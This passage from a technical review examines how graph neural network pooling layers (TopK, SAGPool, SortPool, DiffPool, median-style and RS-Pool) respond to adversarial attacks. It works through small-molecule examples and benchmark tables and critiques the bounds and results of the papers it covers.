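Before the attack, TopK keeps the middle carbon and the oxygen. After it, the end carbon scores 0.0004 higher than the oxygen and replaces it in the pooled graph. The graph embedding moves by 0.47, about 25 times as far as it would under sum pooling of all three atoms. The amount by which the first coordinate exceeds the second grows from 0.17 to 0.84, so a classifier that thresholds this difference anywhere between those values would change its prediction. With $p=(1,1)$, the end carbon and the oxygen would tie, and the layer would have to choose between them by some other rule, such as the numbering of the atoms, which pooling is supposed to ignore.

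The output of TopK jumps, whereas attention weights change smoothly, even if steeply. TopK therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, even when all embeddings are small. A guarantee for a single graph is still possible. Dividing by $\|p\|$ ensures that a score never moves further than its embedding does. If the last kept node scores $g$ higher than the first dropped one, the selection can't change as long as every embedding moves by less than $g/2$, which is only 0.0035 for ethanol.

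Larger graphs have more near ties between node scores, but each one affects the output less. Suppose a DD graph with 284 nodes has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the layer keeps half of the nodes. Consecutive scores are then about 0.0035 apart, so a tiny change can swap a kept node for a dropped one. But if the network averages the 142 kept nodes, one swap replaces less than 1% of the average. An attacker who can move every score by 0.01 could swap about three nodes, or 2% of those kept, so on a graph like this the average changes almost smoothly as the scores move.

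The jumps are most dangerous in small molecules and in the later stages of hierarchical pooling, where few nodes remain. Lee, Lee and Kang (2019), in *Self-Attention Graph Pooling*, tried keeping a half or a quarter of the nodes at each of three stages. Keeping a quarter reduces a 39-node PROTEINS graph to 10 nodes, then 3, then 1. Their network takes the mean and maximum of the node features after every stage and adds up the results, so its output depends less on the last remaining node.

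Selection also lets a feature attack change the edges that later layers use, which is impossible with flat pooling. If an attack made TopK drop ethanol's middle carbon, the end carbon and the oxygen would have no edge between them and could no longer exchange messages. Gao and Ji were concerned about isolated nodes because they hinder the flow of information, not because of attacks. Their method connects surviving nodes that lie up to two steps apart in the unpooled graph, which would join these two atoms.

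### Scores that depend on the neighbours

The method that Lee and colleagues proposed, SAGPool, gets its scores from an extra graph convolution:

$$Z=\tanh\big(\hat A H\theta\big).$$

$H$ has one node embedding per row, $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\hat A$ is the matrix of GCN weights. SAGPool keeps a fixed share of the nodes and multiplies each kept embedding by its score. Lee and colleagues criticise gPool because it computes scores without using the edges. The difference is smaller in practice than in the formulas, because Gao and Ji place a GCN layer before each pooling layer, so the embeddings they score already contain information about each node's neighbours.

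SAGPool's extra convolution lets an attacker get a node dropped by changing features one step further away than TopK allows. After one message-passing layer on ethanol, the oxygen's features affect the end carbon's SAGPool score but not its TopK score. The extra averaging doesn't necessarily make near ties safer. With $\theta=(1,1.02)$, it halves both the oxygen's lead over the end carbon (before the tanh) and the effect that changing the end carbon has on that lead, so raising the end carbon's first feature by just over 0.02 swaps their ranking under either method.

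Selection also makes the attacker's task harder. Gao and Ji point out that without the gate, training could not adjust $p$, because choosing nodes is a discrete step with no useful gradient. The gate supplies a gradient, but only for the nodes that the layer currently keeps. This gradient measures how the loss responds to a change in the oxygen's embedding, but not what would happen if the end carbon took the oxygen's place. PGD can therefore stop just short of a harmful swap, so a TopK or SAGPool network may look more robust under PGD than it is.

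### Sorting the nodes

SortPool, introduced by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2018) in *An End-to-End Deep Learning Architecture for Graph Classification*, sorts the nodes instead of summing them. It first joins each node's embeddings from all message-passing layers into one row. It then sorts the rows from largest to smallest by the last coordinate of the final layer's embedding, using earlier coordinates only to break ties. Finally, it keeps the first $k$ rows, or adds rows of zeros if the graph has fewer than $k$ nodes.

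The head receives the rows in this order, so a change in rank changes its input even if the rows themselves stay almost the same. Suppose SortPool sorts ethanol's three GCN embeddings by their second coordinate, which is 0.50 for the oxygen, 0.41 for the middle carbon and 0 for the end carbon. An attacker who can change that feature at only one atom, and wants to swap the first two rows, should change it at the end carbon. Changing it at the oxygen would move the middle carbon's embedding almost as much as the oxygen's, because the two atoms are neighbours. Raising the end carbon's second feature by 0.225 raises the middle carbon's second coordinate to 0.50 and leaves the oxygen's embedding unchanged. The rows $(0.41,0.50)$ and $(0.74,0.50)$ then swap, and the head's input jumps by 0.47, whereas with sum, mean or max pooling it would not jump.

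A node that moves from the bottom of the list to the top pushes every other row down by one. SortPool also has the same kind of threshold as TopK at row $k$, where a node can drop out completely.

How much harm a swap does depends on the head. Zhang and colleagues use one-dimensional convolutions, which apply the same filters to each row, followed by max pooling over neighbouring rows and further convolutions. If two swapped rows fall into the same max-pooling window, the window's output doesn't change. If they fall into different windows, it can. (Sorting every coordinate separately, as some pooling layers for point clouds do, avoids these jumps.)

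As with TopK, the gradient reflects only the current arrangement. Zhang and colleagues pass gradients back through the layer by remembering the sorted order, which is enough for training, but these gradients give an attacker no information about other orders.

### Merging nodes into clusters

DiffPool, which Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, drops no nodes. It runs two separate GNNs on the same graph. One computes an embedding for each node, collected in a matrix $Z$. The other decides how to distribute each node over a fixed number of clusters:

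$$S=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GNN}_{\text{pool}}(A,X)\big),\qquad X'=S^\top Z,\qquad A'=S^\top A S .$$

Each row of $S$ holds one node's shares in the clusters, and these shares add up to 1. $X'$ and $A'$ are the features and edge weights of the new graph, whose nodes are the clusters. DiffPool can repeat this on the new graph, and at the end it merges all remaining nodes into one cluster, which amounts to sum pooling.

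In this layer, a changed feature affects the node embeddings, the shares and the new edge weights. Suppose DiffPool assigns ethanol's atoms to two clusters as follows and uses the earlier GCN embeddings as $Z$.

| | Share in cluster 1 | Share in cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Middle carbon | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Oxygen | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The clusters get the features $(1.23,0.25)$ and $(0.83,0.65)$, and every entry of $A'$ is 1. Suppose an attack changes the middle carbon's shares to 0.6 and 0.4 but not its embedding. The features become $(1.30,0.29)$ and $(0.75,0.61)$. In the pooled graph, the weight of the first cluster's edge to itself rises from 1 to 1.2 and the second cluster's falls to 0.8, even though the attack doesn't change $A$.

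Each node's shares add up to 1, so the cluster features always add up to the sum of the node embeddings, here $(2.06,0.91)$ both before and after. The total edge weight also stays the same. If the network summed the clusters right after merging, the shares would cancel and DiffPool would be exactly as sensitive as sum pooling. The shares matter only because the network runs more message passing on the clusters before summing them.

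The shares also change smoothly. Raising the middle carbon's share from 0.5 to 0.6 requires the difference between its two cluster scores to change by 0.41. But a trained assignment can be steep, because Ying and colleagues add a penalty during training that pushes each node towards a single cluster. A node that belongs almost entirely to one cluster is then hard to move to another, while a node near the boundary between two clusters may switch after a small change in its features, much as under TopK.

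DiffPool makes the attacker's calculation easier because every step is differentiable. PGD can follow gradients through all three routes, so its failure against DiffPool is somewhat better evidence of robustness than its failure against a layer that selects or sorts.

### An attack aimed at the nodes that pooling keeps

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, target the pooling layer's selection of nodes. They describe their attack as the first on GNNs with hierarchical pooling. It lowers the scores of the nodes that the layer would keep, so that other nodes replace them, instead of raising the classification loss.

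The attack computes its changes on a surrogate with one graph convolution, one SAGPool-style pooling layer and two linear layers. The surrogate's node scores are $\hat A\hat A X W\theta$, where $W$ holds the weights of the convolution. The attack goes through the nodes that the surrogate keeps, starting with the highest score. At each node, it computes how the score responds to every possible edge of that node and adds or deletes the edge with the largest effect. It can also take a gradient step on the node's features. It stops when it reaches the budget.

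This objective has a weakness when the attack changes features. Neighbouring nodes share features through message passing, so lowering one node's score also lowers its neighbours' scores. On ethanol, a feature change that lowers the end carbon's surrogate score by 0.42 also lowers the middle carbon's by 0.34, so the gap between them shrinks by only 0.08. Targeting the gap between the scores of the last kept node and the first dropped node would be more direct.

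In the main tests, Tang and colleagues changed edges at 5% of the nodes. If that means one edge per node, they changed about 14 edges in an average DD graph, which has 716. (Their formal budget is much looser, allowing changes to 5% of the entries of $A$. For a DD graph of 284 nodes, that is about 2,000 edges, nearly three times as many as the graph has.) The surrogate's accuracy on DD fell from 76.8% to 49.6%. They then gave the altered graphs to two other networks, one with SAGPool and one with HGP-SL, which selects nodes and then learns new edges between them. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on clean graphs, then after random changes at 5% of the nodes, then after the attack.

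| Dataset | SAGPool | HGP-SL |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 76.0 / 64.4 / 55.4 | 80.0 / 66.1 / 57.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 76.3 / 66.4 / 43.3 | 81.6 / 73.3 / 61.8 |
| ER_MD | 70.6 / 60.0 / 47.8 | 78.3 / 62.2 / 50.0 |
| DHFR | 72.7 / 68.1 / 63.6 | 75.3 / 68.1 / 63.6 |
| AIDS | 95.5 / 93.0 / 89.0 | 98.5 / 92.5 / 78.5 |
| BZR | 87.5 / 85.0 / 85.0 | 90.0 / 87.5 / 82.5 |

The attack usually lowers accuracy by about twice as many points as random changes do, or more. HGP-SL loses more accuracy than SAGPool on five of the six datasets, although the surrogate resembles SAGPool more closely. Some of these differences are tiny. BZR's test set has about 40 graphs, so SAGPool's 2.5-point loss there corresponds to a single graph.

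Feature attacks get much less attention. Tang and colleagues ran them on AIDS and BZR and found that they raised the error rate, but less than edge attacks did. Changing both edges and features did the most damage. They attribute the difference to edges appearing or vanishing completely, while features change gradually. The budgets may explain it just as well. The feature budget caps the sum of absolute changes at 0.05. If that cap applies to the whole graph, the attacker can change a single feature value by at most 0.05, whereas adding or deleting an edge changes an entry of $A$ by 1.

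The results also don't establish that the attack works by making pooling keep the wrong nodes, because a changed edge also alters the node embeddings, and that alone could flip the class. Tang and colleagues support their explanation by showing that two measures of hierarchical structure differ significantly between clean and attacked graphs. Counting how many kept nodes the attack replaces would test it more directly. Tang and colleagues included no network with flat pooling, so the drops don't show whether hierarchical pooling is more vulnerable than a plain sum or mean.

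Later work only partly fills this gap. Wang and colleagues objected in the CAMA paper that the 2020 attack overlooks simple pooling. On MUTAG and NCI1, their own feature attack reduced the accuracy of g-U-Nets, which use gPool, more than that of any of the three networks that pool only by summing, but this did not hold on the other three datasets. The networks also differ in message passing, so pooling may not explain either result. The 2025 comparison by Ennadir and colleagues, covered later, includes SAGPool, TopK and PAN pooling, a variant of TopK whose scores account for nodes several steps away.

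### Random noise in a benchmark of 17 methods

*A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind CAMA, is a broader test that covers 17 pooling methods and 28 datasets. It concludes that methods that merge nodes are more robust than those that drop them.

The benchmark's "noise attacks" are random changes that add edges, remove edges or mask node features with a probability of 50%, without using gradients or the network's output. For graph classification, the noise tests cover eight pooling methods and four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean graphs and then with masked features. The first five methods drop nodes and the last three merge them.

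| Method | PROTEINS | NCI1 | NCI109 | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.8 / 72.6 | 70.3 / 63.9 | 69.7 / 65.2 | 82.8 / 78.2 |
| SAGPool | 74.6 / 73.8 | 73.1 / 63.2 | 71.3 / 66.6 | 81.6 / 64.4 |
| ASAPool | 73.7 / 71.1 | 73.5 / 66.9 | 70.5 / 65.7 | 72.4 / 60.9 |
| PANPool | 70.6 / 72.9 | 73.3 / 66.2 | 70.8 / 66.3 | 78.2 / 71.3 |
| KMISPool | 70.6 / 73.0 | 73.2 / 65.2 | 73.2 / 66.3 | 80.5 / 83.9 |
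| DiffPool | 74.8 / 73.0 | 74.7 / 68.2 | 75.2 / 67.0 | 80.5 / 78.2 |
| MincutPool | 72.4 / 72.4 | 75.5 / 67.1 | 74.3 / 68.2 | 85.1 / 77.0 |
| JustBalancePool | 68.9 / 70.1 | 76.3 / 67.9 | 76.3 / 66.6 | 81.6 / 70.1 |

When features are masked, which group is more robust depends on whether robustness means accuracy after masking or accuracy lost. On NCI1, the merging methods average 67.7% accuracy after masking, compared with 65.1% for the dropping methods. But the merging methods also start higher, and the losses are similar, at 7.8 points for merging and 7.6 for dropping. On NCI109, the merging methods lose more, 8.0 points compared with 5.1. On MUTAG, the average losses are again nearly equal.

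Wang, Luo and colleagues also call KMISPool, which picks nodes that lie far apart in the graph, generally the most robust of the dropping methods. When features are masked, it ranks first among them only on MUTAG. On the other three datasets, it has an advantage only when edges change, if at all.

On PROTEINS, four of the eight methods score higher with masked features than without. Masking can't be helping much, so the features probably matter little there, or the two columns come from different test graphs. The percentages suggest the second explanation, because the clean ones fit a test set of 168 graphs and nearly all of the masked ones fit 164. The benchmark also doesn't specify whether the networks were trained on masked graphs, and such training would make masking at test time less disruptive. MUTAG is too small to support a conclusion, and TopK's masked accuracy there has a standard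 deviation of 16 points. The figures for removed edges also look unreliable, because those for all three merging methods are identical on NCI1 and NCI109, including the standard deviations.

Even without these problems, random masking would provide little evidence about attacks. Noise larger than the gap between two nearly tied scores reverses their order about half the time, so masking does trigger the jumps described above. But random swaps push the prediction in different directions and partly cancel, while an attacker can choose swaps that all favour the same wrong class. On NCI1, TopK lost 6.5 points under masking, while g-U-Nets, which select nodes in much the same way, lost 70 points under CAMA's small, targeted changes.

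## Pooling designed to limit the influence of changed nodes

Statisticians have long studied how to summarise measurements when some may be badly wrong. Two of their standard tools, the median and the trimmed mean, also work as pooling functions. Researchers have since built smoother and more elaborate alternatives, including the one Ennadir and colleagues propose.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a summary is the smallest share of the values that an attacker must control to push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, sum or maximum of $n$ values, one value is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. For the median, the attacker needs about half of the values. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, cite a proof that no summary that shifts and rotates along with the data can have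 a breakdown point above one half.

The trimmed mean is between the mean and the median in robustness. It drops the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest values and averages the rest, so it breaks once the attacker controls $k+1$ values. To pool a graph, the network applies the median or the trimmed mean to each coordinate of the node embeddings separately, as in max pooling.

Take five nodes with one-dimensional embeddings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and let the trimmed mean drop one value at each end:

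| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 becomes 10 | 2.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 become 10 | 4.24 | 3.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 10 | 6.18 | 6.83 | 10 |
| 0.3 becomes 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| every value rises by 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One extreme value moves the mean by almost 2 but the median by only 0.1. The median has no such advantage in the last two rows, which are closer to a typical feature attack. If the attacker can change every node by a small amount, all three summaries move equally far. If the attacker can change only one node slightly, they pick the middle one, and the median moves five times as far as the mean.

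This also holds for larger graphs. Suppose 39 values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Changing one value can move the median only as far as the next value, about 0.026 away, while the mean moves by 1/39 of the change. The mean moves further than the median only if the value changes by more than the full range of the data. Median pooling protects against large changes at a few nodes but gives no extra protection against small changes at every node.

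Message passing weakens even that protection, because the breakdown point refers to changed embeddings, and each node in the attacker's budget can change several of them. In a chain of 30 atoms, two layers spread a change at one atom to five embeddings. Changing three well-spaced atoms, only a tenth of the molecule, therefore changes 15 embeddings, which is enough to break the median.

### When the unusual nodes decide the class

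A pooling function that ignores a minority of nodes can't tell an attacker's nodes from informative ones. Heptane is a chain of seven carbons. Replacing the last carbon with an oxygen gives hexanol, an alcohol. After one GCN layer without learned parts, using the same two features as for ethanol, pooling gives:

| | Heptane | Hexanol |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.00, 0) | (0.87, 0.13) |
| Max | (1.07, 0) | (1.07, 0.50) |
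| Trimmed mean | (1.00, 0) | (0.91, 0.08) |
| Median | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 0) |

With median pooling, the two molecules have the same graph embedding, so no classifier head can separate them. The oxygen affects only two of the seven embeddings. A second layer would spread its feature to a third embedding, but three of seven is still a minority. The trimmed mean keeps some of the signal because trimming removes only one of the two affected embeddings.

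Median pooling would probably work badly for predicting toxicity, because a few atoms can make a molecule toxic. The loss should be smaller when the class depends on the overall composition of the graph.

### Soft medoids and soft medians

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann addressed attacks on node classification instead. An attacker who adds edges gives a node false neighbours, and a GCN layer averages them with the real ones. In one of their examples, false neighbours making up about a quarter of the inputs were enough to push the average outside the region that the real ones span.

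They started from the medoid, which is the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing one point is a discrete step, so they replaced the choice with a weighted average, the Soft Medoid. Written for node embeddings, it is

$$h=\sum_u s_u h_u,\qquad s_u=\frac{e^{-D_u/T}}{\sum_v e^{-D_v/T}},\qquad D_u=\sum_v\|h_u-h_v\| .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour central points. The result approaches the medoid as $T$ approaches zero and the mean as $T$ grows. This weighting resembles attention pooling, but it uses distances instead of learned scores.

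Geisler and colleagues prove that the breakdown point is about a half for every finite $T$, however close the function is to the mean. To see why, place all $a$ clean points at the origin and all $b$ attacked points together at distance $p$. Each attacked point has total distance $ap$ and each clean point has $bp$, so the ratio of their weights is

$$e^{-(a-b)p/T}.$$

If most points are clean, this ratio falls exponentially as $p$ grows. The attacked points move further away, but their weight shrinks so fast that their influence approaches zero.

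An attacker can therefore move the Soft Medoid further with a moderate change than with an extreme one. On the five numbers above with $T=1$, changing 0.1 to 10 moves the Soft Medoid from 0.30 to 0.36. Changing 0.1 to 0.8 instead moves it to 0.40 and the mean to 0.44. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown point describes unlimited changes, which real attackers can't make. In their simulations with 50 random points, a high temperature worked very well against distant outliers but left a larger error when many outliers were nearby.

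They also tried a differentiable version of the coordinate-wise median but found it too slow for message passing, which repeats the calculation at every node in every layer. Its speed would matter less in graph-level pooling, where the network would compute it only once per graph. The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of nodes, or about 40,000 distances for an average DD graph, which should be manageable.

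Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced the Soft Medoid with the Soft Median, which weights each neighbour by its distance to the coordinate-wise median. It therefore needs one distance per neighbour instead of one per pair. They found that the Soft Median was similarly robust and used much less memory.

Both papers study structural attacks on node classification. On the citation network Cora ML, the Soft Medoid made a graph neural network about three times as robust by Geisler and colleagues' measure, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform as a readout under feature attack. In the closest test on whole graphs, Ennadir and colleagues used the Soft Median inside message passing, followed by different pooling layers. None of the three papers used the Soft Median or the Soft Medoid to pool a whole graph.

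Their results do show that the pooling layer can waste a defence in the layers before it. On DD, under a gradient attack on edges, replacing the GCN with Soft Median layers raised attacked accuracy from 12.6% to 51.2% with mean pooling. With sum pooling it went from 6.7% to 14.9%, and with max pooling it stayed at about 8.5%. (They don't state the attack budget for the Soft Median runs, so the comparison with the GCN assumes that it was the same.)

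### Learning weights for sorted values

The mean, maximum, median and trimmed mean are all weighted sums of sorted values. If a column of embeddings is sorted from largest to smallest, the maximum puts all its weight on the first position, the median puts it on the middle one, and the mean spreads it evenly. Max pooling fixes these weights, but a network could instead learn them from data. With adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, it could learn to put less weight on the positions that attackers exploit.

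Researchers tested this idea on point clouds several years before the graph experiments. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, found that sorting-based pooling helps adversarial training. Their layer, DeepSym, sorts each coordinate separately and passes the sorted column through several learned layers. Earlier sorting-based designs needed exponentially more parameters as they got deeper, and DeepSym avoids this. The learned layers expect a fixed number of inputs, so when a cloud has a different number of points, DeepSym resamples the sorted values by interpolation.

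One study compared pooling layers in PointNet, a widely used point cloud classifier, using a perturbation budget of 0.05 and attacks that included 200-step PGD and black-box methods. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), summarizes the result as showing that fixed operations such as max pooling weaken adversarial training, while learned sorting-based pooling improves robustness.

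A partial test on graphs followed in the defence experiments of Ennadir and colleagues. They included adversarial training and SortPool, which sorts whole nodes by a single coordinate instead of sorting each coordinate separately. The attacks changed edges. Each cell gives attacked accuracy in percent, first after ordinary training and then after adversarial training:

| Pooling | PROTEINS | DD | ER_MD |
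|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 45.8 / 45.8 | 6.7 / 7.3 | 40.4 / 42.6 |
| Mean | 34.2 / 31.3 | 12.6 / 18.6 | 44.5 / 45.7 |
| Max | 28.2 / 18.5 | 8.7 / 6.7 | 45.8 / 44.2 |
| SortPool | 31.8 / 51.5 | 16.6 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 34.9 |

The results on PROTEINS closely resemble the point cloud result, with SortPool gaining about 20 points and max pooling losing 10. But SortPool loses 9 points on DD, and almost nothing changes on ER_MD. Adversarial training helps so little overall that it may have been weak, and one dataset is little evidence that the point cloud finding extends to graphs. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with DeepSym on graphs under feature attack.

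### RS-Pool: keeping only the dominant direction

Ennadir and colleagues wanted to avoid dropping or down-weighting nodes, because graphs in graph classification are often small and losing a few nodes can lower clean accuracy. Their method, Robust Singular Pooling (RS-Pool), instead summarises the node embeddings by a direction.

Let $H$ be the matrix with one node embedding per row, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Multiplying $H$ by $v$ gives one number per node, which measures how far that node's embedding extends along $v$. The dominant right singular vector $v_1$ is the direction for which the sum of the squares of these numbers is largest. The square root of that sum is the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. The second singular value, $\sigma_2$, is the same quantity for the best direction perpendicular to $v_1$. RS-Pool returns

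$$h_G=\tau v_1,$$

where $\tau$ is a positive scale factor.

As the textbook section *Power iteration* explains, no exact method exists in general for computing singular vectors, so programs approximate them step by step. RS-Pool computes $S=H^\top H$, starts from a random unit vector, and repeatedly multiplies it by $S$ and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part along $v_1$ more than the rest, so the vector turns towards $v_1$.

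For ethanol's GCN embeddings,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.91&0\\0.74&0.41\\0.41&0.50\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1.54&0.51\\0.51&0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1.32 and 0.47. Two different starting vectors lead to almost the same result:

| Iterations | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.800) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.902, 0.432) | (0.772, 0.635) |
| 2 | (0.930, 0.368) | (0.917, 0.398) |
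| 3 | (0.933, 0.360) | (0.932, 0.364) |
| exact $v_1$ | (0.934, 0.359) | (0.934, 0.359) |

Each iteration multiplies the error by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$, about one eighth here. Ennadir and colleagues use two iterations with a GCN and five with a GIN. After two iterations, the random start still visibly affects the result, which also complicates attacks.

They describe $v_1$ as the main direction of variation. This is inaccurate because RS-Pool, unlike principal component analysis, doesn't first subtract the average embedding. When all embeddings are non-negative, as they are after ReLU, $v_1$ mostly reflects that average. Ethanol's average embedding points along (0.91, 0.40), less than three degrees from $v_1$.

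### One changed node out of 39

Ennadir and colleagues argue that attacks usually distort a few embeddings and leave the dominant direction stable. By the standards of robust statistics, though, RS-Pool does worse than the mean because it squares each node's contribution.

Suppose 39 nodes all have the embedding $(1,0)$, and an attack changes one of them to $(1,\delta)$. This table shows how far the direction of the graph embedding turns:

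| $\delta$ | Mean | RS-Pool | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5° | 1.5° | 0° |
| 5 | 7.3° | 17.8° | 0° |
| 10 | 14.4° | 80.9° | 0° |

RS-Pool and the mean behave alike for small changes. Once the changed node's embedding is more than about $\sqrt{39}\approx6.2$ times as long as the others, it determines the dominant direction. Changes that large may exceed a realistic budget, but RS-Pool has no advantage over the mean in this example, whatever the size of the change. RS-Pool still had the highest attacked accuracy in nearly all of the paper's feature-attack tests, so its accuracy under attack probably has another explanation.

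### The bound from Wedin's theorem

The theoretical case for RS-Pool is an upper bound on how far $h_G$ can move. For a GCN, the proof has three steps:

1. Each node's embedding moves by at most $\big(\prod_\ell\|W^{(\ell)}\|\big)\hat w_u\epsilon$, the limit from message passing. Combining the nodes limits the change in the whole matrix $H$.
2. Wedin's theorem, a result about singular vectors from 1972, turns the change in $H$ into a limit on the angle $\theta$ between the old and new $v_1$. As the paper states it, $\sin\theta\le\|H-H'\|/(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)$, where $H'$ is the attacked matrix.
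3. The distance between two unit vectors at an angle $\theta\le90°$ is at most $\sqrt2\sin\theta$. Multiplying by $\tau$ gives the shift of $h_G$.

The published result is

$$\gamma=\frac{\sqrt2\,\tau\,\epsilon}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W^{(\ell)}\|\Big)\sum_u\hat w_u^2 .$$

The gap $\sigma_1-\sigma_2$ is the important new term. If it is small, the top two directions are nearly tied, and a tiny change can swap them. For example, changing $H$ from $\begin{pmatrix}2.01&0\\0&1.99\end{pmatrix}$ to $\begin{pmatrix}1.99&0\\0&2.01\end{pmatrix}$ turns $v_1$ by 90 degrees. RS-Pool's output can therefore change abruptly near a tie, much like TopK's. Ennadir and colleagues expect near ties to be rare, because message passing makes embeddings more alike, and they list the dependence on the gap as a limitation. They also extend the bound to exact ties, but the extended bound limits only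 how far the plane of tied directions moves, not which vector RS-Pool picks from that plane.

The proof contains two errors with opposite effects on the bound. In the first step, the change in $H$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_u\hat w_u^2}$, but the proof drops the square root, which makes the bound too large. In a graph of 39 nodes that all have the same number of neighbours, the sum is 39 and its square root is 6.2.

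The second error makes the bound too small. Wedin's theorem uses the gap between $\sigma_1$ of one matrix and $\sigma_2$ of the other, not the gap within the clean matrix. Take

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H'=\begin{pmatrix}1.9&0\\0&2.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The change has norm 1.1 and the clean gap is 2, so the inequality in step 2 gives $\sin\theta\le0.55$. But $v_1$ turns by 90 degrees, so $\sin\theta=1$. Ennadir and colleagues take the reliance on the clean gap as support for their claim that RS-Pool reduces the effect of adversarial noise, so this is more than a detail. A version with only the clean gap does exist, but it needs an extra factor of 2:

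$$\gamma=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\tau\,\epsilon}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W^{(\ell)}\|\Big)\sqrt{\sum_u\hat w_u^2} .$$

If $\sum_u\hat w_u^2$ is at least 4, the published bound is at least as large as this one, so it is true even though the published proof does not establish it. Most benchmark graphs should meet this condition, since the sum equals $n$ when all nodes have the same number of neighbours.

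Ethanol, with a sum of 2.97, doesn't meet it. Under the earlier PGD attack, which moves every atom's features by 0.2, $v_1$ goes from $(0.93,0.36)$ to $(0.78,0.62)$. With $\tau=1$, the graph embedding shifts by 0.30, or 30% of its length, which is below both the corrected limit of 1.15 and the published limit of 0.99. With sum or mean pooling, the same attack shifts the embedding by 26% of its length, so RS-Pool doesn't help on this molecule.

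A corollary bounds the shift by $2\tau$, however sensitive the message-passing layers are, because both graph embeddings have length $\tau$. Any pooling function has such a bound if the network rescales the pooled output to a fixed length.

### A scale factor that the attacker can change

The theorem treats $\tau$ as a constant, but in the experiments Ennadir and colleagues set $\tau=\sigma_1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant they choose and $\sigma_1$ comes from the graph. An attack on the features can therefore change the scale of $h_G$ as well as its direction. If an attack doubled every node embedding, $v_1$ would stay the same but $h_G$ would double. The cap of $2\tau$ is also no longer fixed, because the attacker can raise $\tau$.

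The bound is easy to repair. An attack can't change $\sigma_1$ by more than $\|H-H'\|$, so the shift is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\sigma_1\|v_1-v_1'\|+\|H-H'\|\Big).$$

This choice of scale also makes RS-Pool easier to compare with ordinary pooling, because $\sigma_1v_1$ is a weighted sum of the node embeddings:

$$\sigma_1v_1=\sum_u\frac{h_u\cdot v_1}{\sigma_1}\,h_u .$$

For ethanol, the weights are 0.64 for each carbon and 0.43 for the oxygen. Nodes that extend further along the dominant direction get more weight, so an attacker who enlarges such a node's embedding also increases its influence. If all $n$ embeddings are identical, RS-Pool returns $\sqrt n$ times their mean. In ER_MD, almost every pair of atoms has an edge, so a GCN gives the atoms nearly identical embeddings and RS-Pool is little more than rescaled mean pooling.

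A larger $\alpha$ improves robustness but can lower clean accuracy, as in the earlier PROTEINS test, so Ennadir and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset. They don't report scaling the output of sum, mean or max pooling by a tuned constant in the same way, so part of RS-Pool's advantage could come from this tuning.

### Which vector the code returns

The paper defines the output of RS-Pool as $\tau v_1$, which has one entry per embedding coordinate, but its pseudocode returns $\tau Hv$, which has one entry per node. For ethanol with $\tau=1$, the first is $(0.93,0.36)$ and the second is $(0.85,0.84,0.56)$.

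The second version can't be what Ennadir and colleagues intended. Its number of entries depends on the size of the graph, and renumbering the atoms reorders those entries, which contradicts the paper's proof that RS-Pool ignores node order. The most likely explanation is a slip, since computing $\sigma_1$, the norm of $Hv$, requires $Hv$ anyway. But the experiments used a dense implementation, and such implementations often pad all graphs to the same number of nodes. With padding, $\tau Hv$ would have a fixed number of entries, and the network could run without an error. The paper alone doesn't settle the question, but the released code should.

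The pseudocode for RS-Pool also does not specify the sign of $v_1$. If $v_1$ is a dominant singular vector, so is $-v_1$, and power iteration ends at one or the other depending on its random start. Without a rule for the sign, the same unattacked graph could produce $h_G$ on one run and $-h_G$ on the next, a shift of $2\tau$. The proof that RS-Pool's output does not depend on node order suggests choosing the sign that makes the first non-zero entry positive.

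That rule can itself cause a jump. Suppose a small attack changes $v_1$ from $(0.01,1.00)$ to $(-0.01,1.00)$. The rule then flips the attacked vector to $(0.01,-1.00)$, which is almost the exact opposite of the clean one. The proof of the bound avoids this case by choosing the sign of the attacked vector to agree with the clean one, but a deployed classifier doesn't have the clean graph. The problem disappears if all embeddings are non-negative, because $v_1$ then has no entries of opposite sign. The experiments may well avoid the problem because the networks use ReLU, provided that ReLU also follows the last message-passing layer and that the code fixes the sign or starts from a non-negative vector.

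### Training time

RS-Pool takes longer to train than the other pooling layers on every dataset. These are the average training times in seconds, with two power iterations for RS-Pool:

| Dataset | Sum | TopK | RS-Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 57.0 | 71.3 | 149.0 |
| DD | 1,187.1 | 1,206.4 | 1,293.9 |
| NCI1 | 131.2 | 180.1 | 249.9 |
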